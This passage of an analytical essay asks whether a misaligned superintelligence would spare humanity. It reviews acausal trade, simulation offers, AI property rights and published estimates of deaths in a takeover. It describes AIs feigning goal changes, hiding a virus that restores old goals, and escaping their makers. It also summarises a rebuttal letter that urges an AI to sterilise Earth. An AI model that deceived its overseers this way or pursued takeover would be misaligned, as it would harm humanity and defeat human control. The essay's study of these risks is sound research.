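| 1 in 25,000 | $69 | $1.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | Less than 0.01 cents | $4.4 million |

An extra species is never worth much for drug research, even though a successful drug earns hundreds of millions of dollars. If a species is too unlikely to yield a drug, it isn't worth testing, and if the chance is high enough to justify testing, another species will probably yield the drug first. The highest value estimated for land on this basis was about $21 a hectare, in western Ecuador.

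Rausser and Small (2000), in *Valuing Research Leads*, objected that companies don't test plants at random. Companies know something about which species are promising, and testing those first saves them from paying for many failures. A promising species is therefore valuable even if the company would eventually have found the same drug elsewhere. On this basis, Rausser and Small valued western Ecuador at up to $9,177 a hectare, more than 400 times the earlier figure.

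Costello and Ward (2006) compared the two models in *Search, Bioprospecting and Biodiversity Conservation* and found that most of the difference in results came from the numbers the economists had put into each model, not from testing the promising plants first. Using figures they considered more defensible, they concluded that drug companies would have little incentive to pay for conservation.

Humans resemble the species in the last column more than the others. No other species on Earth has language, science or a recorded history, so if a superintelligence someday needed something that only such a species could provide, it couldn't test another species instead. Humans are also an unusually well-studied lead, which gives them some of the extra value that Rausser and Small described. The $9,400 figure therefore doesn't justify dismissing humanity's option value.

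But n should include everything that might do the same job, not just other species. Drug companies can design molecules as well as look for them in plants. A superintelligence could try simulations, new kinds of minds, or humans it recreates later, and it could keep adding to the list. A promising lead would also save it less than it saves a drug company if it could test the unpromising ones with little effort. And unlike the plants in the model, humans might try to shut the superintelligence down.

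Even if nothing could replace humanity as a whole, other humans could replace most individuals. Suppose the AI might someday need a trait that one person in a million has. If it kept ten million people chosen at random, the chance that none of them had the trait would be about one in 22,000. With 20 million, it would be about one in 500 million. Keeping the other eight billion people would then add little, much like keeping one more plant species when there are 250,000.

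## Other powerful agents who might reward restraint

An AI that wanted humans only for its own purposes could probably make do with a few million. But it might have to deal with another powerful agent that cares what happened to the rest. If that agent would reward the AI for keeping humans alive, or punish it for killing them, humans would be useful to the AI without having to do anything.

An AI that wants work done or questions answered can replace humans with whatever does the job with the fewest resources. But to earn a reward from another agent, it has to supply what that agent asked for. An agent that wanted eight billion free people wouldn't reward the AI for keeping a small captive population instead, as long as the agent could tell the difference.

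### Other AIs and the safety of property

The nearest powerful agent that would reward restraint might be another AI. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that if a group of superhuman AIs violently took everything humans own, each of them would have to wonder whether it was next. He compares humans to Alaskans. Alaska's total wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war if Alaska resisted. Assadi thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards and the economy would collapse.

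The AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) describes how AIs might come to depend on human property law. For a few decades, they would be smarter than people in some ways and dumber in others, so they would have to work with people and would become part of the same economic system. Once they no longer needed people, they might still leave human property alone, because seizing it could damage capital markets in general.

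This protects us only if several AIs rely on property rights in their dealings with each other and see robbing humans as a precedent for robbing AIs. The second condition is doubtful. In the nineteenth century, the United States took an enormous amount of land from Native Americans, while settlers confidently kept buying and selling land among themselves. AIs could likewise agree that only AIs' property is safe. They would have more reason to worry about the precedent if they differed greatly in strength, because an AI that expected to fall behind might not want the strong to get used to robbing the weak.

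AIs might not need property law to trust each other. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could inspect each other's minds for honesty. If that proved too hard, they could redesign themselves to be easier to check, or jointly build a third AI that both trusted to represent them. Humans couldn't take part in such deals. If the deals are possible, an AI can kill every human and still show another AI that it will keep its promises.

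An AI might also worry about its own successors, since building a smarter AI would put it in much the same position as the humans who built it. Turchin suggests that it would test new versions of itself for benevolence, by which he means roughly not destroying their creators and respecting their creators' values. The AI could set an example for its successors by sparing humans. But a successor that shared its goals wouldn't need the example, and one with different goals would have little reason to follow it. An AI that knew how to make its successor respect its creator could do so without keeping any humans. The example would matter only if the AI had to rely on its successor learning by imitation.

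### Strangers in space

A more ambitious argument is that an AI should preserve its creators in case it meets aliens who would reward such restraint. Its proponent calls this policy "preserve progenitors". The argument draws on Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" model, in which some civilisations expand very fast, but are so rare and so young that their light hasn't reached us yet. If the model is right, humanity appeared early, and an AI from Earth should expect to meet other civilisations, perhaps within hundreds of millions of years. The model relies on disputed reasoning about how typical we are and assumes that advanced civilisations tend to expand. But the AI doesn't have to believe the model for the argument to apply, as long as it is unsure whether it will ever meet anyone.

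If a superintelligence meets aliens, they may want to know what it did to its creators. An alien AI that was loyal to its own creators might punish an AI that had killed its makers. Others might take it for a ruthless maximiser and exclude it from their alliances. The 2023 letter to a future superintelligence adds that humans could act as ambassadors to biological aliens. It also warns that aliens who had picked up our broadcasts or were already watching might be able to tell survivors from people the AI had recreated.

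How much weight an AI gives to this depends partly on its decision theory, the rule by which it chooses between actions. The proponent considers three kinds:

- Causal decision theory picks the action that causes the best results. An AI that followed it would spare humans only if it expected this to change how others treated it, and would stop once it no longer expected that.
- Evidential decision theory picks the action that the agent would be happiest to learn it had chosen. Sparing humans might be good news, because it would suggest that the AI was the restrained kind that gets on with its neighbours. But killing them might be good news too, if it suggested that the AI was ruthless and efficient and AIs like that tended to survive.
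- Functional decision theory, like the related updateless theory, has an agent choose as if it were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. If sparing its creators means that similar AIs elsewhere spare theirs, and it would rather live among AIs like that, it has a reason to spare humans even if nobody ever finds out.

The proponent thinks the argument is strongest for an AI of the third kind. But a paperclip maximiser gains when a distant AI deals fairly with it, not when that AI spares its own creators. If all such AIs killed their creators but treated each other honestly, each would get both the benefits of cooperation and the extra resources. The AI would have a better reason to spare us if it expected to meet someone much stronger than itself. It might then want all similar reasoners to spare the weak, because it could be one of them.

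### Whether aliens would learn anything

Sparing humans would earn an AI a good reputation only if an untrustworthy AI wouldn't do the same. But it would take such a tiny fraction of an AI's resources that one planning to cheat its alien neighbours could easily do it too. The proponent compares this to a rich philanthropist giving away a little money for the sake of his image, and answers that an AI could provide stronger evidence by treating humans much more generously. That would help only if generosity were harder for an AI that planned to cheat, but two AIs that are equally indifferent to humans give up the same amount by being kind to them, whatever they intend to do to the aliens.

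AIs might differ in patience. An impatient AI would lose far more of what it values than a patient one would by delaying its expansion to shelter people, so sparing them could show that an AI was patient and would therefore value a long relationship. But an AI that has spent millions of years crossing space has already shown that it is patient.

The AI could also fake the evidence that it had treated humans well. A friend of the proponent's asked what would happen if the AI altered people so that they smiled for the cameras. If that took fewer resources than keeping them well, the AI would do it, and aliens who expected this would ignore the smiles. The proponent replies that an AI that had looked after its creators would want to prove it, and might invite observers or keep durable records, but admits that this is one of the weaker parts of the argument. Observers who arrived after millions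 of years might find it very hard to distinguish an old human civilisation from one that the AI had recently restarted to show them.

Yudkowsky and Soares's point about inspecting minds also applies here. If an alien AI could read our AI's mind and see that it kept its bargains, it wouldn't need to check how our AI had treated us. The proponent answers that it's dangerous to open your mind to a stranger who may be smarter than you. The stranger could learn your weaknesses, and the mind it showed you in return could be a fake. Outsiders can see that an AI's creators are still alive without either side exposing its mind.

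This is a reasonable point about a first meeting, but the aliens would learn only that the AI had spared some creatures who couldn't hurt it. They might not care much about that. Australia objects to Japanese whaling and to the treatment of live cattle exported to Indonesian slaughterhouses, but these objections have very little effect on its relations with either country. If the aliens did care, humans might side with them against the AI, which would give the AI a reason to kill us before the aliens arrived.

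Aliens who cared about humans could also buy them. Soares thinks an AI that killed everyone might keep scans of our brains in case it later met someone who would buy them. Friendly aliens might then run the scans and give us a small place to live. That would be much better than oblivion, but it isn't preservation. The AI could sell the scans whether or not it kept anyone alive, so this trade would give it a reason to spare us only if buyers offered more for people who had never been killed. Buyers might also want human minds for reasons other than kindness.

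*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) suggests that there may already be a "cosmic host", meaning whoever has the most influence at the largest scale, and that its preferences or agreements might amount to norms for newcomers. Bostrom thinks we may have both moral and selfish reasons to build a superintelligence that would be a good cosmic citizen, and that it might be arrogant to insist on human norms no matter what. He is advising the builders of AI and does not predict that a misaligned AI would spare humans. But a misaligned AI that believed in the host might follow its norms out of self-interest.

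The superintelligence would then need to know whether the cosmic host wants creators kept alive. Nobody has any evidence about this, and a host that disliked species that build dangerous AIs might prefer us gone. *What can we say about the cosmic host* raises the worry that the idea of a cosmic host is mostly unfalsifiable. The idea also assumes a lot about what superintelligences want, whether aliens are rational and expansionist, and whether very different minds end up thinking alike.

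### Trade without contact

Some agents who might care about us are too far away for any message to reach them. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who can't communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do.

Suppose two agents in distant galaxies can each give up 1 unit of something they value to produce 10 units of what the other values. Neither will find out what the other did. A causal reasoner keeps its unit, because its choice can't affect the other galaxy. But if the two think alike, one agent's decision to help is evidence that the other will help too. If deciding to help raises the probability of receiving help by q, an evidential reasoner expects to gain 10q and lose 1, so it helps whenever q is more than 0.1. In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld argued that agents who reason this way could cooperate on a very large scale, each giving some weight to what the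 others value.

Soares has argued that a superintelligence clever enough to understand this still wouldn't leave us a few stars out of general cooperativeness. His argument uses a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the original problem, a predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1 million in a second box only if it expects you to leave the $1,000 behind. Functional decision theory recommends leaving it as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. In Soares's variant, someone has filled the second box regardless of what you were going to do, so you should take both boxes, as functional decision theory also recommends.

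Humans who build an AI without being able to tell whether it will give them anything in return are giving it everything it needs whether or not it will. An AI that wants paperclips then gets more of them by giving nothing back. To strike a bargain, the humans would have to be able to read the AI's mind well enough to release it only if it really would keep its side. Soares thinks that people who could do this could probably build an AI that shared their values instead.

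That rules out a deal with the humans who built the AI, but it might still be able to make one with humans elsewhere who succeeded in aligning theirs. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history is constantly splitting into branches, and in some of them people like us may build an aligned superintelligence. Similar civilisations might also exist elsewhere in a large enough universe. With the help of a superintelligence, they could study AIs like ours in great detail and reward only those that spare people. They might well want to, because giving up a few planets would be a tiny loss to a civilisation with billions of galaxies, and many of its members might care a great deal about billions of people being killed.

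### A test the AI can't recognise

One way to make such an offer is through a simulation. In his 2007 proposal on SL4, Nelson promised that if humanity ever got a friendly AI, it would make copies of the rogue AIs that might have been built instead, run them in simulated worlds, and switch off any that destroyed the simulated humans. A real rogue AI that knew of this promise couldn't be sure it wasn't one of the copies.

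Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, replaces most of the threat with a payment. A future civilisation would simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. Whenever an AI took over one of these worlds, the simulators would watch whether it did three things:

1. It prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI, but otherwise leaves people alone.
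2. It alters itself so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm humans, and so that people can live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
3. It does this before it becomes capable enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.

An AI that passed would get ten planets in the real universe, and one that failed could expect at best a server to run on. An AI in the real world would face the same choice without knowing it was real. By making the commitment, it would give up one planet if it was real and gain ten if it wasn't. It would eventually work out that it was real, but by then it could not go back on its commitment.

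Unlike other acausal trades, this one could work on an AI that reasons causally, because if the AI might be in a simulation, sparing people might cause it to receive planets. This matters because nobody knows how a superintelligence would reason. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that acausal decision theories can be best by their own standard without helping an agent acquire the most resources. Matolcsi would run a great many simulations for the same reason. An AI that only adds up expected paperclips doesn't care whether one simulated AI gets ten million planets or a million simulated AIs get ten each, but an AI that considers how likely it is to be in a simulation might care very much.

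(Bostrom's "Hail Mary" proposal also involves distant superintelligences, but it would have designers give their AI the goal of following the lead of AIs that might exist elsewhere. That doesn't help with an AI that already has some other goal.)

Matolcsi would reduce the AI's reward in proportion to the number of people killed in the takeover, but would still give two planets to an AI that permanently left some population alive and free. He would also give two to an AI that killed everyone but ran them as uploads, provided that the uploads were conscious in the way people are. Improvements to Earth could earn up to ten more planets. Unlike the earlier reasons for sparing humans, this one requires the AI to let them run their own lives, because the one offering the reward wants that.

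Ten planets wouldn't be enough, since the AI would lose far more than one planet by delaying its expansion. Matolcsi accepts this and says the simulators should offer an AI significantly more than it expects to lose. He estimates that a year's delay would lose it at most one part in 100 million of the reachable resources, even if rival aliens are expanding towards us.

The AI must also take the offer seriously and be able to commit itself to the deal for a billion years, which means solving alignment for its successors. Even then, it might kill billions of people while taking power. Matolcsi expects it to accept a smaller reward if using weapons of mass destruction improved its chances of taking over the world.

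### What Soares accepts and what he doesn't

Before Matolcsi wrote, Soares had argued that an AI could tell when it was in the real world, because reality contains vastly more computing power than any simulation that present-day humans could run. The AI could check by solving problems that need a lot of computing power. But Matolcsi's simulators would own galaxies and could interfere with the AI's sensors and even its thinking.

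Soares also asks why simulators would reward kindness to humans rather than, say, giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi replies that descendants of a civilisation like ours are the obvious candidates to run simulations of this moment in its history. One commenter pointed out that an AI that had taken over could also run simulations to reassure its younger self that killing everyone was safe. Matolcsi answers that the rewards would take more resources than the simulations. The AI would have to offer bigger rewards than the humans did, but an AI that values all planets equally wouldn't give up more than one planet to gain one, whereas some humans would give up many to save Earth.

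Their main disagreement is about how many successful civilisations there are. A person's 20% credence that we will solve alignment reflects their own uncertainty, and doesn't imply that 20% of the branches starting from today succeed. The problem might be so hard for people like us that we fail in nearly all of them. If success required 75 fair coins to all land heads, the surviving branches would have about one part in 4 × 10²² of the total weight. Soares calculates that even if the survivors traded away everything they had, they would struggle to get a single star for the rest of us.

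Matolcsi and another commenter replied that this didn't fit Soares's decision to work on AI safety. Small quantum events decades ago could have determined whether he was born. If his existence reduces the chance of a takeover by even one in ten billion, then branches that succeed can't be much rarer than that. Soares agreed that the odds improve greatly if the branches separated decades ago. But he thought the people in those branches would care less about us in particular and would have many more doomed populations to rescue.

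Humans might also get help from aliens who had solved alignment, under a kind of insurance in which species contribute resources to help those that build a misaligned AI. Soares expects the required contributions to be large because so many species would fail. Other parties would compete for this help. For example, an AI that had taken over another world might offer its last two planets in exchange for someone else's last one.

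Some doubted that the winners would keep their promise. One commenter compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures when he grows up. Matolcsi thought that an adult might well keep the vow if it involved only one hundred-millionth of his money.

After a private discussion about a bet, Soares conceded part of the argument. He now accepts that an AI should take the simulators' offer if the simulation is convincing and the AI can't tell its own situation from the simulated ones. He had thought that simulators couldn't work out which AIs really exist and would waste their offers on imaginary ones. But they could wait until a species in their own region of space was about to release a misaligned AI, and test that one.

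Soares still thinks the simulation adds nothing. Instead of secretly paying an AI two stars for giving its creators one, the simulators could reveal themselves, buy the creators for one star and give them the other. He therefore regards the scheme as a complicated way of selling humans to aliens, and expects the outcome to be strange, not necessarily nice. The two arrangements do differ, however, because buyers who reveal themselves after a takeover can buy only what the AI has kept, which may be a set of brain scans. The AI has a reason to keep people alive from the start only if it expects buyers to pay more for living people than for scans.

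### How large the offer would have to be

Suppose sparing humans would lose an AI one billionth of everything it could have, about 60 times what it would lose by delaying its expansion for a month. Let n be the number of successful civilisations for each AI like this one, counted by the resources they control. Let w be the share of those resources that they spend on rewarding such AIs, and a the probability the AI gives to the whole story, including that it will be paid only if it spares people. The AI should spare them if

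n × w × a > 10⁻⁹.

If one civilisation succeeds for every thousand that fail, and each spends a ten-thousandth of what it owns on rewards, there is a ten-millionth of a universe available for each AI. An AI that gives the story a 10% chance expects a hundred-millionth, ten times what it would lose. It should accept as long as it gives the story more than a 1% chance. With other numbers, the offer fails:

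| Successes per failure (n) | Share spent on rewards (w) | AI's confidence (a) | Expected reward as a multiple of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1/100 |
| 1 in 10 billion | Everything | 100% | 1/10 |
| 1 in 4 × 10²² | Everything | 100% | Almost nothing |

The third row uses the figure from the reply to Soares, which was meant only as a minimum. If it were the true number, the survivors couldn't make up for the AI's loss even by giving away everything they had. If the AI would lose only the one part in 60 billion from a month's delay, the survivors would still have to give up about a sixth of everything. So successful branches have to be fairly common in absolute terms, not just far more common than Soares suggested, or aliens have to make up the difference.

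The inequality also leaves out anyone who would reward the AI for killing us. In the first row, sparing humans gains the AI a net nine billionths of a universe, so it would kill us if its expected reward for doing so were larger than that. Simulators who wanted gold obelisks would matter little, because the AI could build one and still spare humans. Simulators who want us alive seem likelier to make offers than those who want us dead, but this is a guess about the motives of unknown beings.

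Turchin wants the AI to do more than let humans survive. He asks it to spend a millionth of its resources on benevolence, which for a galaxy-sized AI would be the output of about 100,000 stars. He thinks the AI would gain more than that in safety, because it is probably in a simulation. But the reward in the first row is only a hundredth of what he asks the AI to spend.

It would be just as hard to induce an AI to leave people free. If doing so added a one-in-a-million chance that they would destroy the AI, as in the earlier example, the reward in the first row would again be a hundred times too small, though it would be ample for keeping people alive under guard. Matolcsi's simulators would therefore have to offer a far larger reward to secure people's freedom, or accept that the people they saved would live as prisoners.

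## Whether the reasons add up and whether they last

An AI that found no single reason strong enough to spare people might still have many weak ones. Turchin's message contains about 40 arguments, and he thinks their combined weight is too great to ignore when sparing humanity would take so few resources. He even considers it safe to say that humans are worth 1% of everything an AI could have. That would be enough reason to spare them, since 1% is about 600 million times what the AI loses by delaying its expansion for a month, but he doesn't derive the 1% figure.

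### Adding up small chances

Suppose each of the 40 arguments has a 1% chance of being sound. If they are independent, as Turchin says, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If they all rest on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as low as 1%.

But an AI that maximises its expected result doesn't need to know the chance that at least one argument is sound. It needs the sum, over all the arguments, of

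p × (b − s),

where p is the chance that the argument is sound, and b and s are the benefits from living humans and from the best substitute if it is, as in the preservation test. As long as the benefits can be added together, this sum is the same whether the arguments stand or fall together.

If each argument has a 1% chance of being sound and would then be worth a billionth of everything, its expected value is one part in 100 billion. That is less than the one part in 60 billion lost in a month's delay, so no single argument would be enough reason to preserve humans. The 40 arguments combined are worth 24 times that loss. So Turchin is right that reasons too weak to matter separately can be enough together.

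This assumes that nothing else could provide those benefits. If substitutes could provide 99% of each one, the total would fall to about a quarter of the loss, and the AI would do better to kill everyone. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, where he argues that Bernard Arnault wouldn't pay $77 for an Oreo cookie, however much he wanted it, if he could buy one for less elsewhere.

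The AI wouldn't need 40 different substitutes either, because one could weaken several arguments at once:

| What the AI has | Arguments it weakens |
|---|---|
| Machines that can run its industry | Trade, labour, taxation |
| Reliable simulations of people | Research on humans, advice about the AI's goals |
| A reliable way to remake humans | Option value, research on humans |
| A few thousand captives | Research, option value, repairs after a disaster |
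| A way to prove its honesty to other AIs | Respect for property, reputation with aliens |

A reward from someone who insists on living people is harder to replace. Many of Turchin's arguments involve such rewards, but several of those assume that the AI may be in a simulation, and they would all fail if the AI became confident that it wasn't.

The AI can't always get every benefit from the same people. For example, it can't put them to work and also observe how they live when left alone. Where the benefits are compatible, a small group may provide all of them, so additional reasons to preserve humans would not necessarily be reasons to preserve more of them.

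### Reasons on the other side

A rebuttal to the 2023 letter *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* is also addressed to a future AI and answers the letter's arguments one by one. The letter suggests that biological aliens might punish an AI for killing its makers. The rebuttal's writer replies that most advanced aliens are probably machines, and that many may have escaped from their own makers. The writer also argues that if the AI is in a simulation, other AIs might be running it to see whether humans enslave their machines. Since the AI can never rule out a trap, the writer says, it will have to risk one if it ever wants to be free.

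The writer mainly argues that people would never accept being ruled by an AI and would keep plotting against it. Rebels on Earth would need only clean water, shelter and food, whereas machines depend on long supply chains that rebels could cut. The writer concludes that the AI should sterilise the Earth after moving a few thousand people to a space station, where it could turn off the air if they caused trouble.

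Most of these replies don't imply that the AI would be rewarded for killing people. Aliens who killed their own makers may not care what our AI did to us, and a test of whether humans enslave machines wouldn't necessarily reward a machine for exterminating them. These possibilities make a reward for sparing people less likely, but they don't imply a penalty for sparing them. The danger of rebellion is a reason against keeping people alive, though a much weaker one if they are under guard. The writer agrees that there are good reasons to keep some humans.

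Turchin answered the claim that remote possibilities cancel out by arguing that an AI that spares people can still kill them later. Another problem with the claim is that two possibilities cancel exactly only if they are equally likely and equally important. Suppose sparing people has ten chances in ten million of bringing a reward worth everything, and killing them has nine chances in ten million of bringing an equal reward. The difference of one in ten million favors sparing them, and is about 6,000 times the loss from a month's delay. If the two chances were swapped, the AI would have an equally strong reason to kill. Remote possibilities could therefore decide whether the AI spares people, but nobody could say which way, because nobody can estimate such chances to within 10%.

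Turchin acknowledges that an AI could ignore all tiny chances of huge payoffs, to protect itself from people who invent them. This rule would weaken the case for sparing humans, because it would remove most of the remote benefits of sparing them, along with the remote danger that they destroy the AI, but leave the small, nearly certain loss from delay. Turchin replies that some of his possibilities aren't remote, since he puts the chance that the AI is in a simulation above 50%. Even if he is right, that doesn't answer Soares's question of why the simulators would reward kindness to humans.

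### How long usefulness lasts

Bostrom argued that agents tend to protect their final goals, so an AI that values humans for their own sake has a reason to keep valuing them. If it values them only as a means, it has no reason to protect its need for them. The more important that need is, the more the AI gains by finding another way to meet it, just as a factory that gets an essential part from a single unreliable supplier gains by finding another source.

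Turchin himself says that kindness for practical reasons will stop as soon as nobody is watching, and he considers sincere benevolence much more reliable. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares observes that people haven't taken cows apart for raw materials partly because we don't yet know how to make anything more useful from the parts. A commenter on *Varieties of Doom* thinks that respect for ordinary people grew because armies and economies came to need them. If so, the automation that worries Drago and Laine could undermine that respect too. But this history is contestable, since people have also campaigned for the rights of those who were of no use to them.

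Having many reasons helps less with duration than one might expect. Suppose that any one of 40 reasons would be enough by itself to keep people alive, and that each has a 0.1% chance of ending in any given year. A single reason would last 1,000 years on average. With 40 independent reasons, the first would end after about 25 years, the next after about 26 more, and so on until the last was gone after

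1,000 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/40) ≈ 4,300 years.

Forty reasons to preserve humans would therefore last only about four times as long as one. If a single invention could end them all, they would last at most until the AI invented it.

Turchin accepts that sparing humans must be worthwhile at every moment of the AI's existence. He argues that it will be, because an AI that has settled half the galaxy has little use for Earth's matter and little to fear from its inhabitants. He is partly right, because most of the loss from sparing humans comes from the initial delay. By Ord's figures, once the AI's expansion no longer depended on Earth, leaving the planet its sunlight would take only about one part in 2 × 10²⁹ of the starlight the AI could reach. If the benefit of having humans were initially worth a billionth of that starlight and halved every century, it would exceed this loss for about 6,700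 years.

So people who survived the first few years might be safe from the AI's demand for resources for a long time, although, as Christiano pointed out, a tiny preference can decide the outcome when so little is at stake. Turchin claims that people's usefulness would always fall more slowly than the resources needed to keep them, but nobody knows either rate.

### Whether an AI would bind itself

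A temporary reason could have a permanent effect if it led the AI to change its own goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a paperclip maximiser that is about as intelligent as a human and expects its programmers to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was strong enough to break it. It therefore rewrites its goals to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, so it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it becomes able to.

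This would also solve Goldstein's problem of deals that fall apart when one side is getting stronger. Miller and colleagues think an AI would usually do it only under three conditions:

- It expects the change to serve its present goals.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Those agents can at least partly see what its goals are.

The last condition matters because an AI would gain even more by pretending to change its goals, if it got away with it. Suppose the programmers will let it run only if they believe it will leave people half of everything, and that an honest change would convince them 95% of the time. By changing honestly, the AI can expect 47.5% of everything for paperclips. It does better by pretending and keeping everything if its chance of getting away with this is above 47.5%. If people asked for only a thousandth, an honest change would leave it with about 94.9%, so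 it would pretend only if its chance of success were higher than that. People who could check an AI's goals fairly well might therefore be safer asking for little.

Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could also cheat by really changing its goals, but first hiding a virus in its own code that later restores the old ones. The changed AI wouldn't want this and would search for the virus, but it might not find it. People who foresaw the trick would have less reason to trust the change, which would make changing less attractive to the AI. But if everyone knows that an AI could make itself honest, its failure to do so looks suspicious.

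An AI that is already far stronger than everyone else has no reason to bind itself, so it would have to do so while people could still switch it off. A new goal also might not last. Miller and colleagues expect that if many equally advanced AIs were competing to survive, each would give up almost everything it originally cared about to become a more attractive ally. An AI could lose its concern for humans this way, just as it could lose a goal of making paperclips. It might guard against that by accepting only changes that also serve its earlier goals, but if the competition were close enough, AIs that did so would die out.

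### What people have estimated

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that a misaligned AI takeover would kill about 50% of people on average and would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. He defines extinction as everyone dying within 300 years as a result of the takeover, so the 25% does not cover extinction after that.

He starts from the claim that an AI with effectively all the power, no concern for people and no outside incentive would kill everyone. Survival therefore depends on the AI caring at least slightly, or on someone else paying it. He thinks there is an 85% chance of at least a small motive of either kind, and a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The AI might be impatient or in a race with others, or it might simply never get round to such a minor priority, as often happens in human organisations. That gives

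0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68,

or about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He also allows a 30% chance of a much larger motive, and some chance that the AI doesn't want to expand quickly. After these adjustments, he puts the chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity at 25%, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

He adds a 4% chance of extinction because the AI actively wants people dead, and a 5% chance from the takeover itself if growth doesn't kill everyone. These come to about 23%, which he gives as roughly 25%. He thinks about 35% of people would die in the remaining cases, so the expected share of deaths is

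0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

Human labour and knowledge play almost no part in Greenblatt's argument. He mentions that an AI might spare people to keep human allies for a while, but in his account people who survive do so mostly because the AI is slightly kind or because others compensate it for sparing them. He doesn't say how he divides the 85% between these two reasons, so it's hard to tell how much he supports instrumental reasons.

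The result depends heavily on that 85%. One commenter on the notes thought there was at most a 10 to 15% chance that the AI would have even a small motive, with nearly all of that chance coming from dealings with aliens. With that figure, Greenblatt's first calculation gives an 8 to 12% chance that a small motive saves people, instead of about 70%.

Another critic expects either very few people to die or nearly everyone. The critic argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, so an AI would either lose early or have a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths down until they are overwhelmed, and then deaths rise suddenly. The critic compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

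The critic's estimates, which include futures without a takeover, are:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of people die | 63% |
| Between 1% and 99% die | 8% |
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant in a kind of zoo | 29% |

If a takeover happens, the critic expects 89% of people to die. The table gives the same figure if its last two rows are the takeovers and half of humanity dies in the middle row, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is about 0.89.

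The comparison with aircraft is weak because nobody chooses how many passengers a crash will kill, whereas an AI could choose to move some people into shelters and let the rest die. The last row also combines extinction with the captive population that many instrumental reasons would support, so the 89% could be right even if an AI nearly always kept a few people alive.

*Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (Miller, 2023) relies much more on humans being useful. Miller puts humanity's overall chance of survival at 10 to 40%, and thinks our best hope is that even an unaligned superintelligence might see a practical benefit in preserving us. His range isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's figures, which assume that a takeover has already happened.

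These numbers are all personal judgements. Nobody has observed a takeover, and multiplying several guesses together doesn't make the result any better founded than the guesses. Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative.

### Writing to the machine

Turchin estimates that a message like his has about a 1% chance of making an unsafe AI safer. A reader objected that people who want to live would argue against their own extermination whether or not they were right, so the AI should treat their arguments as weak evidence. Turchin answered that a strong interest in the outcome may help someone find strong arguments, and that wanting to live makes a person more likely to keep a bargain.

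An AI that can check an argument doesn't need to trust its author, but it could probably have thought of the argument itself. A commenter made this point in reply to *Should we publish arguments for the preservation of humanity*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum. Turchin agrees that a superintelligence would reach his conclusions on its own, but fears it might reach them too late, so he writes for a younger AI that is still improving itself.

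A letter could still tell an AI something it couldn't work out alone, such as what people have promised to do. The author's credibility matters here, and Turchin damages his own. He tries to stop anyone else from manipulating AIs with false claims by declaring that at least one of several statements about himself is true, including that he is a messenger from the owners of the simulation. An AI that recognised this as a bluff might also doubt his promises.

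Threats could backfire too. The 2023 letter includes a warning that programmers may have hidden a trap in the AI's code, and one reader shared a reply from the Bing chatbot saying that an AI might take some of the letter's reasons as blackmail. Three of the letter's four authors had argued in the 2020 paper that an AI might change its goals so that it would never give in to blackmail.

Letters might also work by influencing an AI during training, whether or not their arguments are good. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on different mixtures of text, then asked them to choose between a good and a bad action in situations an AI might face. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time. That rate fell to 9% when about 1% of the training text was invented documents about AIs behaving well, and rose to 51% with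 documents about AIs behaving badly. After further training in helpfulness and safety, and with an instruction to behave well, the model trained on the good examples still chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of a similar method on a larger model. Training on documents about good or bad AIs affected the model's answers to questions like those Tice and colleagues had used. But in more realistic conversations and tasks, training on documents about good AIs gave no consistent advantage over training on documents about bad ones. The OpenAI researchers used much less text and added it later in training, so their result doesn't refute the earlier one, but it makes the effect look fragile.

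One letter would be a tiny part of any training set. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens, or word fragments, of invented documents, enough for more than a million documents of 4,000 tokens each. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* calls any one story "a drop in the ocean" and notes that developers could leave out text they thought harmful. The invented documents showed AIs behaving well, not AIs calculating that people were useful. A million letters about the usefulness of humans might teach an AI to spare them only while they were useful.

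Some letter-writers suggest new ways people could be useful to the AI. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation* suggests that humans might notice the AI's blind spots, and asks the AI to improve human minds as far as it considers safe. But smarter humans would be more dangerous to the AI, and it could build other minds to check its work.

The early reader worried that the 2023 letter might persuade an AI to keep people alive in miserable conditions, and that worry applies to Turchin's message too. He wants an AI to prevent death and unbearable suffering, leave people free, and create a world that most people now alive would agree wasn't hell, but his arguments that humans are useful don't give it a reason to do all of that. According to the rebuttal, an AI that wanted to study dreams or hallucinations might need only a collection of human brains.
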